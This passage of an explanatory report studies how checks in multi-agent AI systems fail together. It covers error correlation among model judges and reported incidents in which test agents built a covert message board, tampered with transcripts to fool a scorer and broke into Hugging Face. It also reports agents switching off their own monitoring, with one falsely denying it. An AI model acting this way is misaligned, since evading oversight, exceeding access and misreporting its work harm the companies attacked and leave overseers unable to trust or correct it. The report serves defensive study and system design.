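| 0 | 1% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 55% |
| 1 | 10% | 100% |

At a correlation of 0.5, the second check still catches almost half of the dangerous actions that the first one misses. But a company that assumed the checks were independent would expect one dangerous action in a hundred to get past both, and the actual rate would be more than five times as high. At a correlation of 1, the second check adds nothing.

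*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) gives a more general version for checks with different error rates. In either version, a company can reduce shared misses by making the checks more accurate or less alike. Starting from the middle row, halving the correlation to 0.25 lowers the shared misses from 5.5% to about 3.3%. Halving each check's miss rate to 5% while keeping the correlation at 0.5 lowers them to about 2.6%.

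### How closely do models' errors match?

The obvious way to make checks less alike is to use models from different companies. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. An answer counted as an error if it differed from the majority view of 100 human annotators. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.39 and ranged from 0.16 to 0.60.

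Kohli converts this into a number of independent votes. For *k* judges with an average correlation *r*, it is

k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

The nine judges were therefore worth about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more judges with the same average correlation could never raise that above about 2.6. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. On two similar sets of questions, the best judge beat the panel by 2.5 and 6.5 percentage points.

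Agreement among the judges was still informative, but less than it appeared. All nine gave the same answer on 319 questions and were right on 290 of them, or 91%. If the company sent every disagreement to a person, 29 errors would still get through, far fewer than any single judge makes, but the person would have to review the other 681 questions. Kohli deliberately included many questions on which people disagree, so ordinary work would probably produce fewer disputes.

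*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found the same weakness in majority voting. When models got its exam-style questions wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions, but voting could not identify which one.

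Using different model families helps less than the correlations suggest. Gorbett and colleagues had 15 open models from five families judge the same true and false claims, and counted how often two models accepted the same false claim. In one version of the test, which used probes to read the models' internal signals, the error correlation was 0.26 for pairs from different families and 0.36 for pairs from the same family. But the mixed pairs still accepted 8.9% of the false claims together, compared with 9.8% for same-family pairs. With another type of probe, mixed pairs did slightly worse than same-family pairs. Individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so a company would learn more by testing the pair it plans to use than by checking who made the models.

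A company can find some shared errors without knowing the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues asked each model about a claim and its opposite. If two models each accept both "the invoice date is correct" and "the invoice date is wrong", they share at least one error. In the models' text answers, this method exposed 30% to 78% of the shared errors. It misses a shared error when both models accept the same false claim and reject its opposite.

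Models may become more alike as they improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors correlated more strongly among accurate models, and among models with the same developer or underlying architecture. Two better models can still make a safer pair of checks, because each misses fewer cases. For example, two checks that each miss 5% of cases, with a correlation of 0.6 between their misses, both miss about 3.1% of cases, compared with about 4.6% for two checks that each miss 10% with a correlation of 0.4.

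The highest correlation comes from forecasting, where *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average of 0.77 between the errors of a GPT, a Claude and a Gemini model on 568 questions, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among people. This figure is hard to apply to monitors. When an unlikely event happens, every sensible forecaster is wrong in the same direction, so even forecasters who work separately will have correlated errors. The human figures also come from earlier research, not from the same questions.

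None of these studies tested monitors on agents' actions, so the correlation between two real monitors could be higher or lower than 0.39. The formula also averages over cases, so it would understate the risk from an agent trying to avoid detection, which would favour cases that both checks miss.

### Don't permissions already prevent this?

A sceptic could reply that this is an ordinary security problem that restricting permissions would solve. If the coder has no permission to edit the monitor's rules, choose the evaluator or change past grades, it can't corrupt those checks, whatever its motives.

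This is largely right about settings, records and the choice of checker. Permissions enforced by software outside the models would stop most of the direct tampering described above, and Muruaga's experiments suggest they work even when an attacker controls the model. They are the best defense against overeagerness, because an overeager agent typically tries to get access that its task doesn't require.

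Permissions do much less to protect the information a check reads. The evaluator needs permission to write grades, and the orchestrator needs permission to write summaries, so they can write false grades or misleading summaries without exceeding their permissions. A monitor may not catch these either. Anthropic says auto mode's classifier targets actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment, and a generous grade doesn't fit any of those categories.

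The objection therefore only partly addresses the other three causes of misbehaviour. Permissions prevent harm from an honest mistake, a planted instruction or an agent's own goal when that harm requires access the agent lacks. They don't help when the agent can cause the harm by writing something false in a report it is supposed to write.

### Do more agents mean more checks?

Another reply is that a larger system has more agents that could notice a problem. Extra agents help most with honest mistakes. If one agent confuses the live database with a test copy, another agent that reads the database's actual settings may well catch the error. The measured correlations are also well below 1, so a second check usually helps somewhat.

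Adding agents doesn't always add different checks. According to Anthropic, subagents in Claude Code go through the same screening pipeline as the main agent. This is sensible, because otherwise an agent could escape the checks by delegating. But it also means that a system of 30 agents may apply one kind of check 30 times and miss the same problems each time.

Adding agents also makes a fault more likely. If each agent independently had a 1% chance of a fault that corrupts a shared record, the chance of at least one such fault would be 1% with one agent and about 26% with 30. But a panel like Kohli's barely improves after the first five judges.

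This objection is weaker for the other causes of misbehaviour. Copies of the same model are likely to be overeager in the same situations. A planted instruction can spread through the reports that agents use to check one another. If training gave a model a goal of its own, other copies might share it, including the one serving as the monitor. A different, cheaper model could be the monitor instead, but Pierucci and colleagues point out that more capable agents can learn to deceive weaker ones.

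### Are today's agents capable of it?

To corrupt a system's checks deliberately, an agent would have to understand how they work, interfere without being noticed and often continue the effort across several sessions. But many subagents handle a single task and remember nothing afterwards. An earlier Anthropic risk report lists constraints on the spread of complex plans as one of the company's protections.

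This is a good answer to the danger of an agent with its own goal, at least for now. It doesn't address honest mistakes or overeagerness, which require no plan, and it is a poor answer to prompt injection, because the attacker can supply the skill and persistence the agent lacks.

Agents' lack of memory also gives only limited protection, because the grades and memory files they write outlast them. Separate copies of a model may act alike without any contact, as the game-building agents did when they named their code branches.

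METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is a pilot study of whether agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could carry out rogue deployments, in which agents run without their developer's permission. According to URIBurner's summary of the study, *AI Safety Assessment · May 2026* (2026), the agents could plausibly have started a small rogue deployment but could not have made it very robust. The study left out indirect ways of undermining human control, which probably include many of the ways an agent could weaken a check.

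### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in the company's own models is low. One of its main claims is that these models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to do harmful things undetected.

In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low as of July 2026, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version,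 they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto publication or remove passages, but Jurkovic and colleagues say that it removed nothing and that their conclusions did not change.

If the risk is low mainly because models have limited capability, the reassurance will weaken as they improve. Anthropic acknowledges in its own assessment that covert capabilities may be stronger than it believes and may change suddenly as models get larger. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automating AI research.

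In its report, Anthropic is also less confident in its safeguards where a correlated failure would matter most. It considers catastrophic harm "likely to be mitigated" if a model is misaligned only in certain contexts, but only "somewhat likely" to be mitigated if the misalignment is pervasive and unknown. Shared models may not be the whole reason, but a pervasive fault could also affect the copies that do the monitoring. The report also includes Claude's review of the risk assessment, which provides little independent check on Claude.

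These assessments cover catastrophic harm, mostly from use inside one developer. A company like the invoicing firm is much more likely to have trouble with an evaluator that grades too generously or a coder that deletes the wrong log, because neither requires skill at deception.

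## Has it happened in practice?

In July 2026, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI was testing found a way to communicate, although the company had meant to isolate them from one another. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, many of them about how to fool the automated scorer for their tests. About 700 of the agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI calls this the first known case of a group of automated agents carrying out an attack without authorisation.

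Two detailed accounts came out on August 26. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with a researcher from the safety group Redwood Research, focuses on what the agents did between July 7 and July 13. OpenAI's technical report also covers the earlier warnings, the security failures and the models' training. The two accounts are not fully independent because OpenAI drew partly on METR's findings, though METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication.

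### From a missing file to a message board

The agents began leaving notes for one another two months earlier, in training. On May 12, according to OpenAI, an agent needed a file of protein data that it couldn't reach. It reasoned that another agent might have the file, so it left a request in a shared internal service that agents use to install software. The next day, other agents found such notes and began writing their own. By May 26, agents had also used the service to access the internet, which was forbidden. Around the same time, an internal team noticed the messages and the internet access.

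On June 26, agents gained administrator access to the service. A security tool raised an alert the next day, and staff traced the activity to a test whose agents were using the service as a message board. The staff on call advised that the test didn't need to be stopped. On July 4, the agents' traffic brought the service down. OpenAI replaced it with a clean copy, closed the weakness the agents had used, and restarted its tests on July 7. But the leaders responsible for handling incidents had not understood how significant the messages were. A day after the restart, agents found a new way to leave messages.

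### A check that did not exist

The agents were taking a hacking test called ExploitGym. In each task, the agent must use a specified flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag. OpenAI wanted to measure the models' full ability, so it had switched off the safeguards that normally block such work.

ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of the tasks were impossible because nobody could break the target program through the named flaw. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. These unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one.

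Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. METR believes they could have passed by submitting these flags. But the agents had read the paper that introduced ExploitGym and concluded that a model would also read their transcripts and disqualify any agent that got its flag without solving the task as intended, a check OpenAI had never put in place.

The agents' belief in the check seems to have discouraged them from submitting flags they hadn't earned, as a real check should. But it also seems to have given them a reason to spend days trying to tamper with their transcripts, the target programs and the scorer. By July 13, they had found no general way past the scorer they imagined, though METR did not look closely at what each agent finally submitted.

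Some agents thought Hugging Face might hold records of other test runs that would reveal how the scoring worked. The attack then developed quickly:

| July 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 8 | Agents start the new message board and reach the internet |
| 9 | A coordinator begins assigning work on defeating the scorer |
| 10 | An agent finds working Hugging Face credentials exposed online and shares them |
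| 11 | Agents run commands on Hugging Face's systems, and hundreds of others join in |
| 12 | Many agents stop at the same moment, for reasons METR could not determine |
| 13 | Hugging Face locks out the rest |
| 16 | Hugging Face discloses the break-in |
| 20 | OpenAI finds evidence that its own agents were responsible |

OpenAI says that by the end, its agents had run code on 41 of the components that process datasets for Hugging Face and had downloaded four private code repositories.

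OpenAI's report says the agents were trying to find or steal solutions, while METR's concludes that they mainly wanted to understand the scorer. METR based this on classifying 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. Of these, 97 showed interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or records of other runs, so most were interested in both. The scorer was the main motive for about 60 and solutions for about 30, but METR had no time to check these labels carefully. The disagreement matters because a way to fool the scorer could help with every task, while a stolen solution helps with only one.

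### Recruiters and volunteers

About ten hours after the new board began, its founder met an agent with the same task and a much larger computing budget. The founder handed over its notes, and the newcomer became a key coordinator of the work on the scorer.

When it was active, this coordinator sent roughly 10% of all assignments on the board. Its share was closer to 20% on July 9 and fell to about 5% by July 11, when other agents were directing the attack on Hugging Face. Agents that took on its assignments often passed parts of the work to others. Of 30 agents that METR picked at random, nine had received work that traced back to the coordinator. Because the sample is small, the true share could be anywhere from about 17% to 48%.

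Nobody had given the coordinator authority over the others. One researcher told METR that the agents' training in collaboration could explain why they followed the coordinator's requests. OpenAI gives a similar explanation for the message board. It trains its models to delegate through an official tool and believes the improvised messaging developed from that training.

The agents also developed rules for claiming ownership of a job, asking others to hold off, and vetoing a plan. One agent considered using email credentials it had found to ask a researcher for access to data. It put the idea to the board, a peer vetoed it as social engineering (manipulating a person to gain access), and the agent dropped it. In another case, an agent gave the others about 40 seconds to object to a risky proposal and went ahead when none did.

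After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some agents began signing their messages cryptographically. At least 19 agents posted keys, and they sent 429 signed messages in all. As with A2A's signed agent cards, a signature could show who sent a message but not whether anyone should obey it.

Some of the experiments could crash an agent's run or ruin its chance of finishing its task. The coordinator appointed recruiters, which looked for agents with little budget left and urged them to volunteer. One agent promised to take part, then tried to delay by two hours. A peer pressed it to keep its word, saying the result would help hundreds of others, and the agent apparently gave in. Another agent agreed to end its run early while it still had a very large budget, reasoning, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

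Many agents wrote about helping their peers, which looks like self-sacrifice, but a number of the volunteers also had little to lose because they thought they had already failed. They expected the imagined check to disqualify any agent that had seen its flag too early. The agent that first proposed one series of experiments abandoned its own attempt minutes before submitting, because the risk to its task was too high.

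More than 90% of the 533 agents already active on the board joined the attack, even though many recognised that it was outside their task. One of them reasoned: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." At least one agent refused because it judged the activity malicious.

METR's scan found three to six agents that considered alerting a person, but none did. Some saw no way to reach anyone, and others raised their concerns on the message board, which meant reporting the problem to the group causing it.

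### Altered transcripts

METR found clear alterations in at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts it examined (about 7%), where the record did not match what the agent had done. All of these were small tests and easy to spot. Agents also tried to rewrite earlier parts of their transcripts, apparently without success. When agents explained in their reasoning why they wanted to tamper with a transcript, their aim was always to fool the scorer, not people.

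The 7% is a share of the agents that had used the message board, not of the tens of thousands that took the test. METR expects the true figure for board users to be somewhat higher, because its scan missed several known cases, including one by the board's founder. If the scan missed one in five altered transcripts, the true figure would be about 9%.

OpenAI reports that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs shown to its graders and monitors. This is hard to reconcile with METR's finding, since METR understood its transcripts to be the authoritative record. The two reports may describe different logs, or OpenAI may not have counted the small tests that METR found.

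The alterations also show how an attack on one check can damage another. The agents altered their transcripts to fool a scorer that never read them, but investigators used those transcripts as part of the evidence for what had happened.

### When the investigators are agents too

Three researchers spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices. Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long, too much for three people to read, so they had agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading, often with subagents of their own. This used about $400,000 in free computing credits from OpenAI and produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which the researchers could check only in part.

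METR calls these agents "often-unreliable". One left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They could also be too charitable. In one case, an attacking agent described a malicious code change in harmless-sounding terms, and the first analysis agent did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second analysis agent then suggested that the first might have exaggerated the problem, because other agents on the board had approved the change.

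GPT-5.6 Sol also powered about 5% of the attackers, so the investigators' tools may have shared some of the attackers' blind spots. METR noticed no case of its analysis agents deliberately misleading it, but could not rule this out.

These weaknesses affect some findings more than others. The break-in is well established, because OpenAI and Hugging Face matched credentials and other traces from their separate investigations. The message count is also fairly reliable, since it comes largely from software that searched the board for fixed patterns.

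Findings about what agents intended are much less certain. For example, METR found that at least 20% of the agents were interested in tampering with their transcripts, but looser definitions gave figures of around 50%. The weakest findings are about things that apparently did not happen. METR saw only rare and weak signs that agents were trying to hide from people, but analysis agents that were too charitable or missed subtle deception would have reported the same thing. AI auditors have also missed things in controlled tests.

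The investigation also depended on OpenAI's cooperation. OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered and could remove non-public information from the report. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where the report notes it. METR also acknowledges that it did not want to discourage companies from inviting outside investigators, and that this affected some judgement calls in the drafting.

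### A major warning or a badly built test?

Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, sees the incident as a major warning. OpenAI also draws serious lessons from it, but attributes it to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events": impossible tasks, models that keep working for a very long time, and messages between agents that drew some of them away from their goal.

Good evidence supports OpenAI's explanation. Nearly all the tasks discussed on the board were unsolved, and agents that could reason for longer were more likely to join. OpenAI later ran ExploitGym with the harness and instructions it uses in its products, and found that attacks on infrastructure could become more than 100 times rarer. Its reviewing agent would also have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the runs it was tested on. However, OpenAI calls these experiments preliminary, and neither protection was in place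 in July.

Others put more weight on weak isolation. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) emphasises that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. If the company had stopped the test on June 27, or given each agent a separate source of software packages, the July attack might not have started.

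Broken tasks and weak isolation explain how the agents got the opportunity, but not why so many took it, because an impossible task doesn't force an agent to break into another company. If OpenAI had spread 20,000 agents evenly over the tasks, about 4,400 would have received a task that no model had solved, more than three times the number that used the message board. Differences in budgets and models probably account for some of this gap.

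Training seems to explain more. About 95% of the attackers ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. Part of that training took place while the earlier message board was active. OpenAI's later review found that training had sometimes rewarded the model for cheating and for probing systems outside its task. Serious unauthorised communication between agents also rose sharply during one training run.

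This supports Cotra's view, because the agents had learned some of these habits before they saw ExploitGym. The circumstances that triggered these habits are also fairly common. The agent that left the first request in May was missing a file, which could happen in any office job. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that OpenAI's agents also used that site as a message board, and that the company kept quiet about it for weeks.

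Still, the agents appear to have acted mostly to pass a test. The incident is strong evidence that training can produce agents that knowingly break rules together to get a good score, but much weaker evidence that agents have lasting goals of their own.

### A group that nobody designed

The July agents were not a multi-agent system in the usual sense, because OpenAI had not set up an orchestrator, rules for what one agent could ask of another, or a monitor to read their messages. The incident therefore can't show how often the checks in a designed system fail. If OpenAI's current monitor had been running, the company might have stopped the group before the break-in.

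The incident does show that agents can set up their own chain of delegation through a service they share. Designed systems have shared services too. If the invoicing company's researcher and coder can both write to the same folder, they have a channel that the orchestrator didn't create and the monitor may not read.

It also suggests that agents may follow a peer that has no authority. In a designed system, the orchestrator is authorized to give instructions, so a subagent would probably be at least as willing to follow an orchestrator that went wrong. Agents did not always cooperate in Anthropic's migration experiment, but they had conflicting assignments, whereas in July a way to fool the scorer would have helped them all.

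Removing the coordinators might not be enough to stop such a group, since new coordinators emerged as the first ones became less active. Activity later fell on July 12, after the leading coordinators' runs ended, but many other agents stopped at the same time, so the cause is unclear.

OpenAI found that on July 19, agents running on a different model in a separate test recovered material left behind in the earlier break-ins and used it to regain administrator access to the software service. A company that shuts down a misbehaving agent therefore also has to find and remove what the agent stored.

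### Instructions taken as permission

Two cases that OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 are closer to how agents are ordinarily used. Both happened during monitored internal coding jobs, and neither required a group of agents.

ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) describes two cases. On October 3, an agent working on a repair switched off automatic alerts to the security team. It took an earlier instruction not to send messages while searching the company's workplace chat as a reason to do this. In the other case, which OpenAI discovered on October 6, an agent was moving a program and removed its monitoring so that the code would match a reference version. The agent then told the user that it had not removed the monitor.

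Both agents considered whether to keep the monitoring, and both treated a routine instruction as permission to weaken it. One ran on GPT-6.1 Sol and the other on GPT-6 Astra, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026). OpenAI had seen several other cases in which agents launched software with monitoring switched off. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says Its AI Agents Weakened Internal Monitoring System* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not rate the two incidents among its most severe.

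OpenAI says the behaviour could be "benign" over-persistence, but that it has no satisfying explanation yet. Overeagerness fits the decisions to weaken monitoring fairly well, because both agents were trying to follow instructions or finish a job. It fits the false denial less well, because the monitor was already gone and the denial did not help complete the task. The agent may have lost track of its own changes or given the answer it thought the user wanted.

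These cases are more relevant to designed systems than the July attack is, because the same misunderstanding could easily occur during delegation. Suppose the invoicing company's orchestrator tells the coder not to send any emails while it tests the fix. The coder might switch off the monitor's email alerts as well. If the orchestrator then asked whether the monitor was still working, the coder might say yes, and the orchestrator could report this to the engineer as fact.

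Calculating a failure rate from these cases requires knowing how many similar jobs agents finished with the monitoring intact. Some cases have probably gone undetected, because an agent that disables its monitor removes one of the main ways of catching it.

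## How can the checks be kept independent of the agents they check?

Both of the October agents could weaken their own monitoring because they had access to its settings. If ordinary software had blocked that access, neither agent could have changed the settings, however it understood its instructions. But blocking access to the settings doesn't protect the information a check reads or the choice of model it runs on, so a company needs several safeguards together.

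### Rules that software enforces

Software that no agent can edit gives the strongest protection for permissions, settings and anything a program can measure. For example, Muruaga's gateway contained most attacks even when an attacker controlled the model.

Software can also grade some work by itself. Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty (2026), in *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?*, gave 1,260 agents coding tasks in which one of the five tests contradicted the written specification. An agent could pass that test only by cheating, for example by writing code that returned the wrong answer for that one input. To measure cheating, software restored the original tests and ran each agent's final code against them, so nothing an agent wrote in its report could change the result.

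A second rule in the same experiment, that agents not discuss their tasks in the team chat, existed only as an instruction. Sixty agents posted there, and all 68 of their posts broke the rule. Software could have enforced it by not giving agents the tool for posting.

Such rules take few resources to run, but people have to write and maintain them, and they block some legitimate work. They also leave the agent's tendencies unchanged. Krishnan (2026), in *How to control an agent swarm*, argues that OpenAI's normal safeguards would mostly have stopped the July attack but would not have revealed whether the agents were still inclined to attack.

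### An enforcer that can gain from leniency

Separation of duties means that one agent does a job, another approves it, and the approver gains nothing by being lenient. Baltaji and Varshney (2026), in *When Transparency Backfires*, tested what happens when the approver can gain from leniency. In each of 4,320 games, five agents received ten points a round for 15 rounds and decided how much to put into a common pool. Each point contributed returned 0.3 to 0.7 points to every agent, so the group gained but the contributor lost. One agent, the leader, could fine the others. In some versions, the others could also offer the leader points.

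These were the average fines that leaders running GPT-5.6 Luna imposed on players who contributed nothing:

| Leader's instructions | Player made no offer | Player offered points | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise its own earnings | 7.7 | 1.8 | 77% |
| Also maximise the group's earnings | 2.1 | 0.4 | 81% |
| Put the group's earnings first | 2.3 | 0.7 | 70% |

Telling the leader to put the group first did not eliminate the gap. Players chose whether to make an offer, so those who did may have differed in other ways from those who didn't. Even so, the leaders could have accepted the points and still imposed the full fine. Leaders running Claude Haiku 5.5 showed no such leniency, but they often fined so heavily that the group lost much of what it gained by cooperating.

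The invoicing evaluator receives no payments, but it would have a similar conflict if the coder also graded the evaluator's work. Separating those roles requires more agents and more handoffs, and each handoff can lose information. Separation also doesn't help if both agents have the same blind spot.

### Blind grading by a different model

A company can hide the author's name from the evaluator and have software apply the pass mark, so the evaluator judges each criterion without knowing whose work it is or what happens to an agent that fails. This should reduce the bias from "own work" labels and the inflated grades that appeared when a low score meant shutdown. Kahn notes that many companies are starting to use agents to assess other agents, so inflated grades could affect ordinary businesses.

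Ozer and colleagues had two different models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.7, classify 1,452 pieces of text without seeing which model had written them or under what conditions. The two judges disagreed on 85, about 6%, and a person settled those. They agreed very well on whether an agent had reported a cheating teammate (κ = 0.89), but less well on whether an agent had excused its own cheating as normal (κ = 0.52). They gave the same answer to the second question 93% of the time, but such excuses were rare, so most of that agreement was on easy cases.

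The work itself cost $51 and the judging cost $26, so checking added about half to the bill. A company that assumed grading was a single cheap step would expect to pay far less. The judges had to read long passages of reasoning, some of them several thousand words long.

The choice of model matters as much as hiding the name, because models can share blind spots. The Cooperative AI Foundation warns that misalignment that develops during a task may also appear in other copies of the same model. If so, another copy of the coding agent's model would be a particularly poor monitor for that agent.

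Blind grading also keeps evaluators from checking high-stakes changes more carefully, because they aren't told the stakes. Software can make up for this by sending risky changes to more evaluators.

### Who should see the record?

If the harness writes the log and the storage accepts only additions, an agent can't erase the record of what it did. This would also protect the router's records from everyone except the evaluator, which has to add grades. It takes little effort inside one company. It is harder between companies, because privacy law can limit central logging and there may be no party that all of them trust, as Pierucci and colleagues point out.

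A permanent record can be hidden from the agents. Baltaji and Varshney tested the effect of showing all the players past contributions, offers to the leader and fines. They also added a player that never contributed but offered the leader one point every round. With GPT-5.6 Luna, this player reduced the group's earnings by 15% to 19% when the history was hidden, and by 20% to 26% when everyone could see it. The other players contributed less when they could see the history, possibly because it showed this player paying the leader and escaping most of the fine.

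Disclosure to agents is therefore different from disclosure to people who can replace the leader. The invoicing company's engineers need the full log, but its coding agents probably don't need to see which of their peers misbehaved without consequences. Making the log permanent also preserves any false reports in it without correcting them.

### Isolation

Isolation limits what agents can pass to one another through shared folders, memory or services, such as the one OpenAI's agents used as a message board.

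Competition authorities use a similar remedy. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) describes how the European Commission made container shipping companies stop signalling future price rises through public announcements, without fining them. Authorities also favour sealed bids, because bidders in an open auction can signal to one another and punish anyone who stops colluding. Two evaluators could likewise submit their grades before seeing each other's.

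Isolating agents can make their work worse, because it stops them from sharing findings. Sharing probably helped in Anthropic's search for security flaws. Isolation is also never complete, because the agents' ordinary output can still carry signals between them, as prices did in Anthropic's pricing game.

The monitor, however, needs to read the subagents' transcripts together. The Cooperative AI Foundation describes a hacking group that got past safeguards by splitting an attack among subagents. A monitor that reads each transcript separately might find nothing wrong.

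### Planted faults

A company can test a check by planting known faults and seeing how many it catches. If a monitor catches all of 60 planted dangerous actions, the company can be 95% confident that the monitor misses fewer than 5% of similar actions. For the same confidence that it misses fewer than 1%, the monitor would have to catch all of about 300.

The same method can measure whether two checks fail together. Suppose both evaluators grade 200 planted faulty changes and each misses 20, including 11 that both miss. Then 5.5% of the faulty changes get past both, compared with 1% if their errors were independent. This is an error correlation of 0.5, measured on the same two models and the same job they do in practice.

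The result applies only to faults like the planted ones. If a model writes the planted faults, it may leave out the kinds that models tend to miss. Planted faults also have to look real. At Google DeepMind, Krakovna, Lindner and colleagues placed test tasks in the company's own research code to see whether Gemini models would scheme, and the models rarely noticed the test. The models did not scheme unprompted, but they sometimes did when the prompt gave them a hidden goal or encouraged them to act more independently. That experiment tested agents, but tests of a check need to be just as realistic. Software must also stop any planted fault the check misses from reaching customers.

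### When to ask a person

People are good at settling a few hard cases but bad at approving a long series of routine ones, as Anthropic's testers demonstrated. A company should therefore send people disagreements between checks, requests for extra permission, and irreversible actions. It should give them the original evidence as well as the agents' summary.

Agents also need a way to reach those people, which some of OpenAI's agents could not find in July. Ozer and colleagues told half of their teams that a human auditor read the chat. In those teams, 6.3% of agents made forbidden posts, compared with 3.2% in the others, although the researchers had expected the auditor to reduce such posts. Most posts, with or without the auditor, pointed out the contradictory test, and 12 were addressed to "the team lead". Some agents seem to have broken the rule to report a problem, so they might well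 use an official channel if they had one.

### The invoicing system, rebuilt

Suppose the invoicing company applies all these remedies. The harness now gives the customer's bug report directly to the monitor and both evaluators. The evaluators run on models from two companies, neither of which made the coder's model.

| Dependency | What changes | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| The coder could change the monitor's settings or logs | Software blocks access | Nothing, if the software works |
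| The coder's report could sway the evaluator | The evaluators see the change and the test results, but not the report | The change itself may look better than it is |
| The evaluator shared the coder's blind spots | Two other models grade the work | Errors common to all three models |
| The orchestrator chose what the evaluator read | The harness supplies it | Nothing, if the harness works |
| The orchestrator's instruction looked like permission | The monitor compares it with the customer's report | Requests that the report leaves unclear |
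| The orchestrator wrote the engineer's only summary | The engineer also gets the evidence | The engineer may read only the summary |
| The researcher's error reached every check | A model compares its report with the logs | Errors in what the researcher chose to look at |
| The evaluator's grades steered the router | A person audits a sample | Errors in the grades nobody audits |

The rebuilt system now also depends on the harness for nearly every remedy. If the company lets its coding agents maintain that software, they can again influence all the checks at once. People would have to review changes to it carefully, which is feasible only if it is small and rarely changes.

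### The cost of 1,000 tasks

To estimate the resources needed, assume that the original system makes 60 model calls per task, including the monitor's, or 60,000 for 1,000 tasks. Assume also that the evaluators disagree on 6% of tasks, as Ozer and colleagues' judges did, that 1% of tasks need permission to touch live data, and that a person audits 2% of tasks from start to finish.

| Addition | Model calls | Human reviews |
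|---|---|---|
| Compare the orchestrator's two instructions with the customer's report | 2,000 | 0 |
| Compare the researcher's report with the logs | 1,000 | 0 |
| Second evaluator | 1,000 | 60 |
| 60 planted actions for the monitor, 60 planted changes for both evaluators | 180 | 0 |
| Requests to touch live data | 0 | 10 |
| Random audits | 0 | 20 |
| Total | 4,180 | 90 |

Model calls rise by about 7%. The bill could rise by more, because a call that reads a whole transcript costs more than one that reads a single action. People also have to write the 120 planted cases, although they can reuse them.

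The 90 reviews take 30 hours at 20 minutes each. The engineer previously approved all 1,000 releases, which took about 33 hours at two minutes each. So the company could free enough time for the careful reviews by giving up the routine approvals.

Whether that is safe depends on the second evaluator. In the earlier example, 100 changes a month are faulty, an evaluator misses 20% of them, and the engineer approves half of those, so ten get through. If the two evaluators' errors correlate at 0.39, the average Kohli measured on a different task, about ten also get past both evaluators. Another 20 or so cause a disagreement, and the table is based on the reviewer catching all of them.

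| What goes wrong | Faulty changes released, original | Faulty changes released, rebuilt |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 10 | 10 |
| One evaluator passes everything | 50 | 20 |
| The orchestrator misrepresents every change | 100 | 10 |

This exchange therefore helps the company only when a component fails. No single agent can now disable every remaining check, and a failed evaluator would be easier to notice because disagreements would rise from 60 to around 100. If the company also keeps the routine approvals, and the engineer still catches half of what the evaluators miss, the figure for an ordinary day falls to about five.

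### Institutional AI's governance graph

Some researchers want to go beyond separate remedies and give agents something like public institutions. In *Institutional AI*, Pierucci and colleagues propose a "governance graph", a public map of the states an agent can be in, such as active, warned, fined and suspended, and what moves it between them. A "manifest" sets out the rules. An "Oracle" detects violations and a "Controller" imposes the listed penalties, while a permanent log records each step. Agents can also earn back good standing.

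The underlying idea comes from economics. A rule restrains an agent that maximises its own payoff if the sanction is larger than the gain from breaking the rule. That assumes the Oracle catches every violation. If it catches only a share *q*, the condition becomes

sanction > gain ÷ q

so a violation that the Oracle catches one time in ten needs a sanction more than ten times the gain.

A companion study by the same group tested the design on a simulated market. Two firms, each run by an agent, decided how much of two products to make. The agents could collude by dividing the market, with each firm specialising in one product. Pierucci and colleagues scored this from 0 (no evidence) to 4 (severe), in 90 runs under each set of rules:

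| Rules | Average score | Severe collusion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.10 | 50% |
| Written ban in the agents' instructions | 3.02 | No reliable improvement |
| Governance graph | 1.82 | 5.6% |

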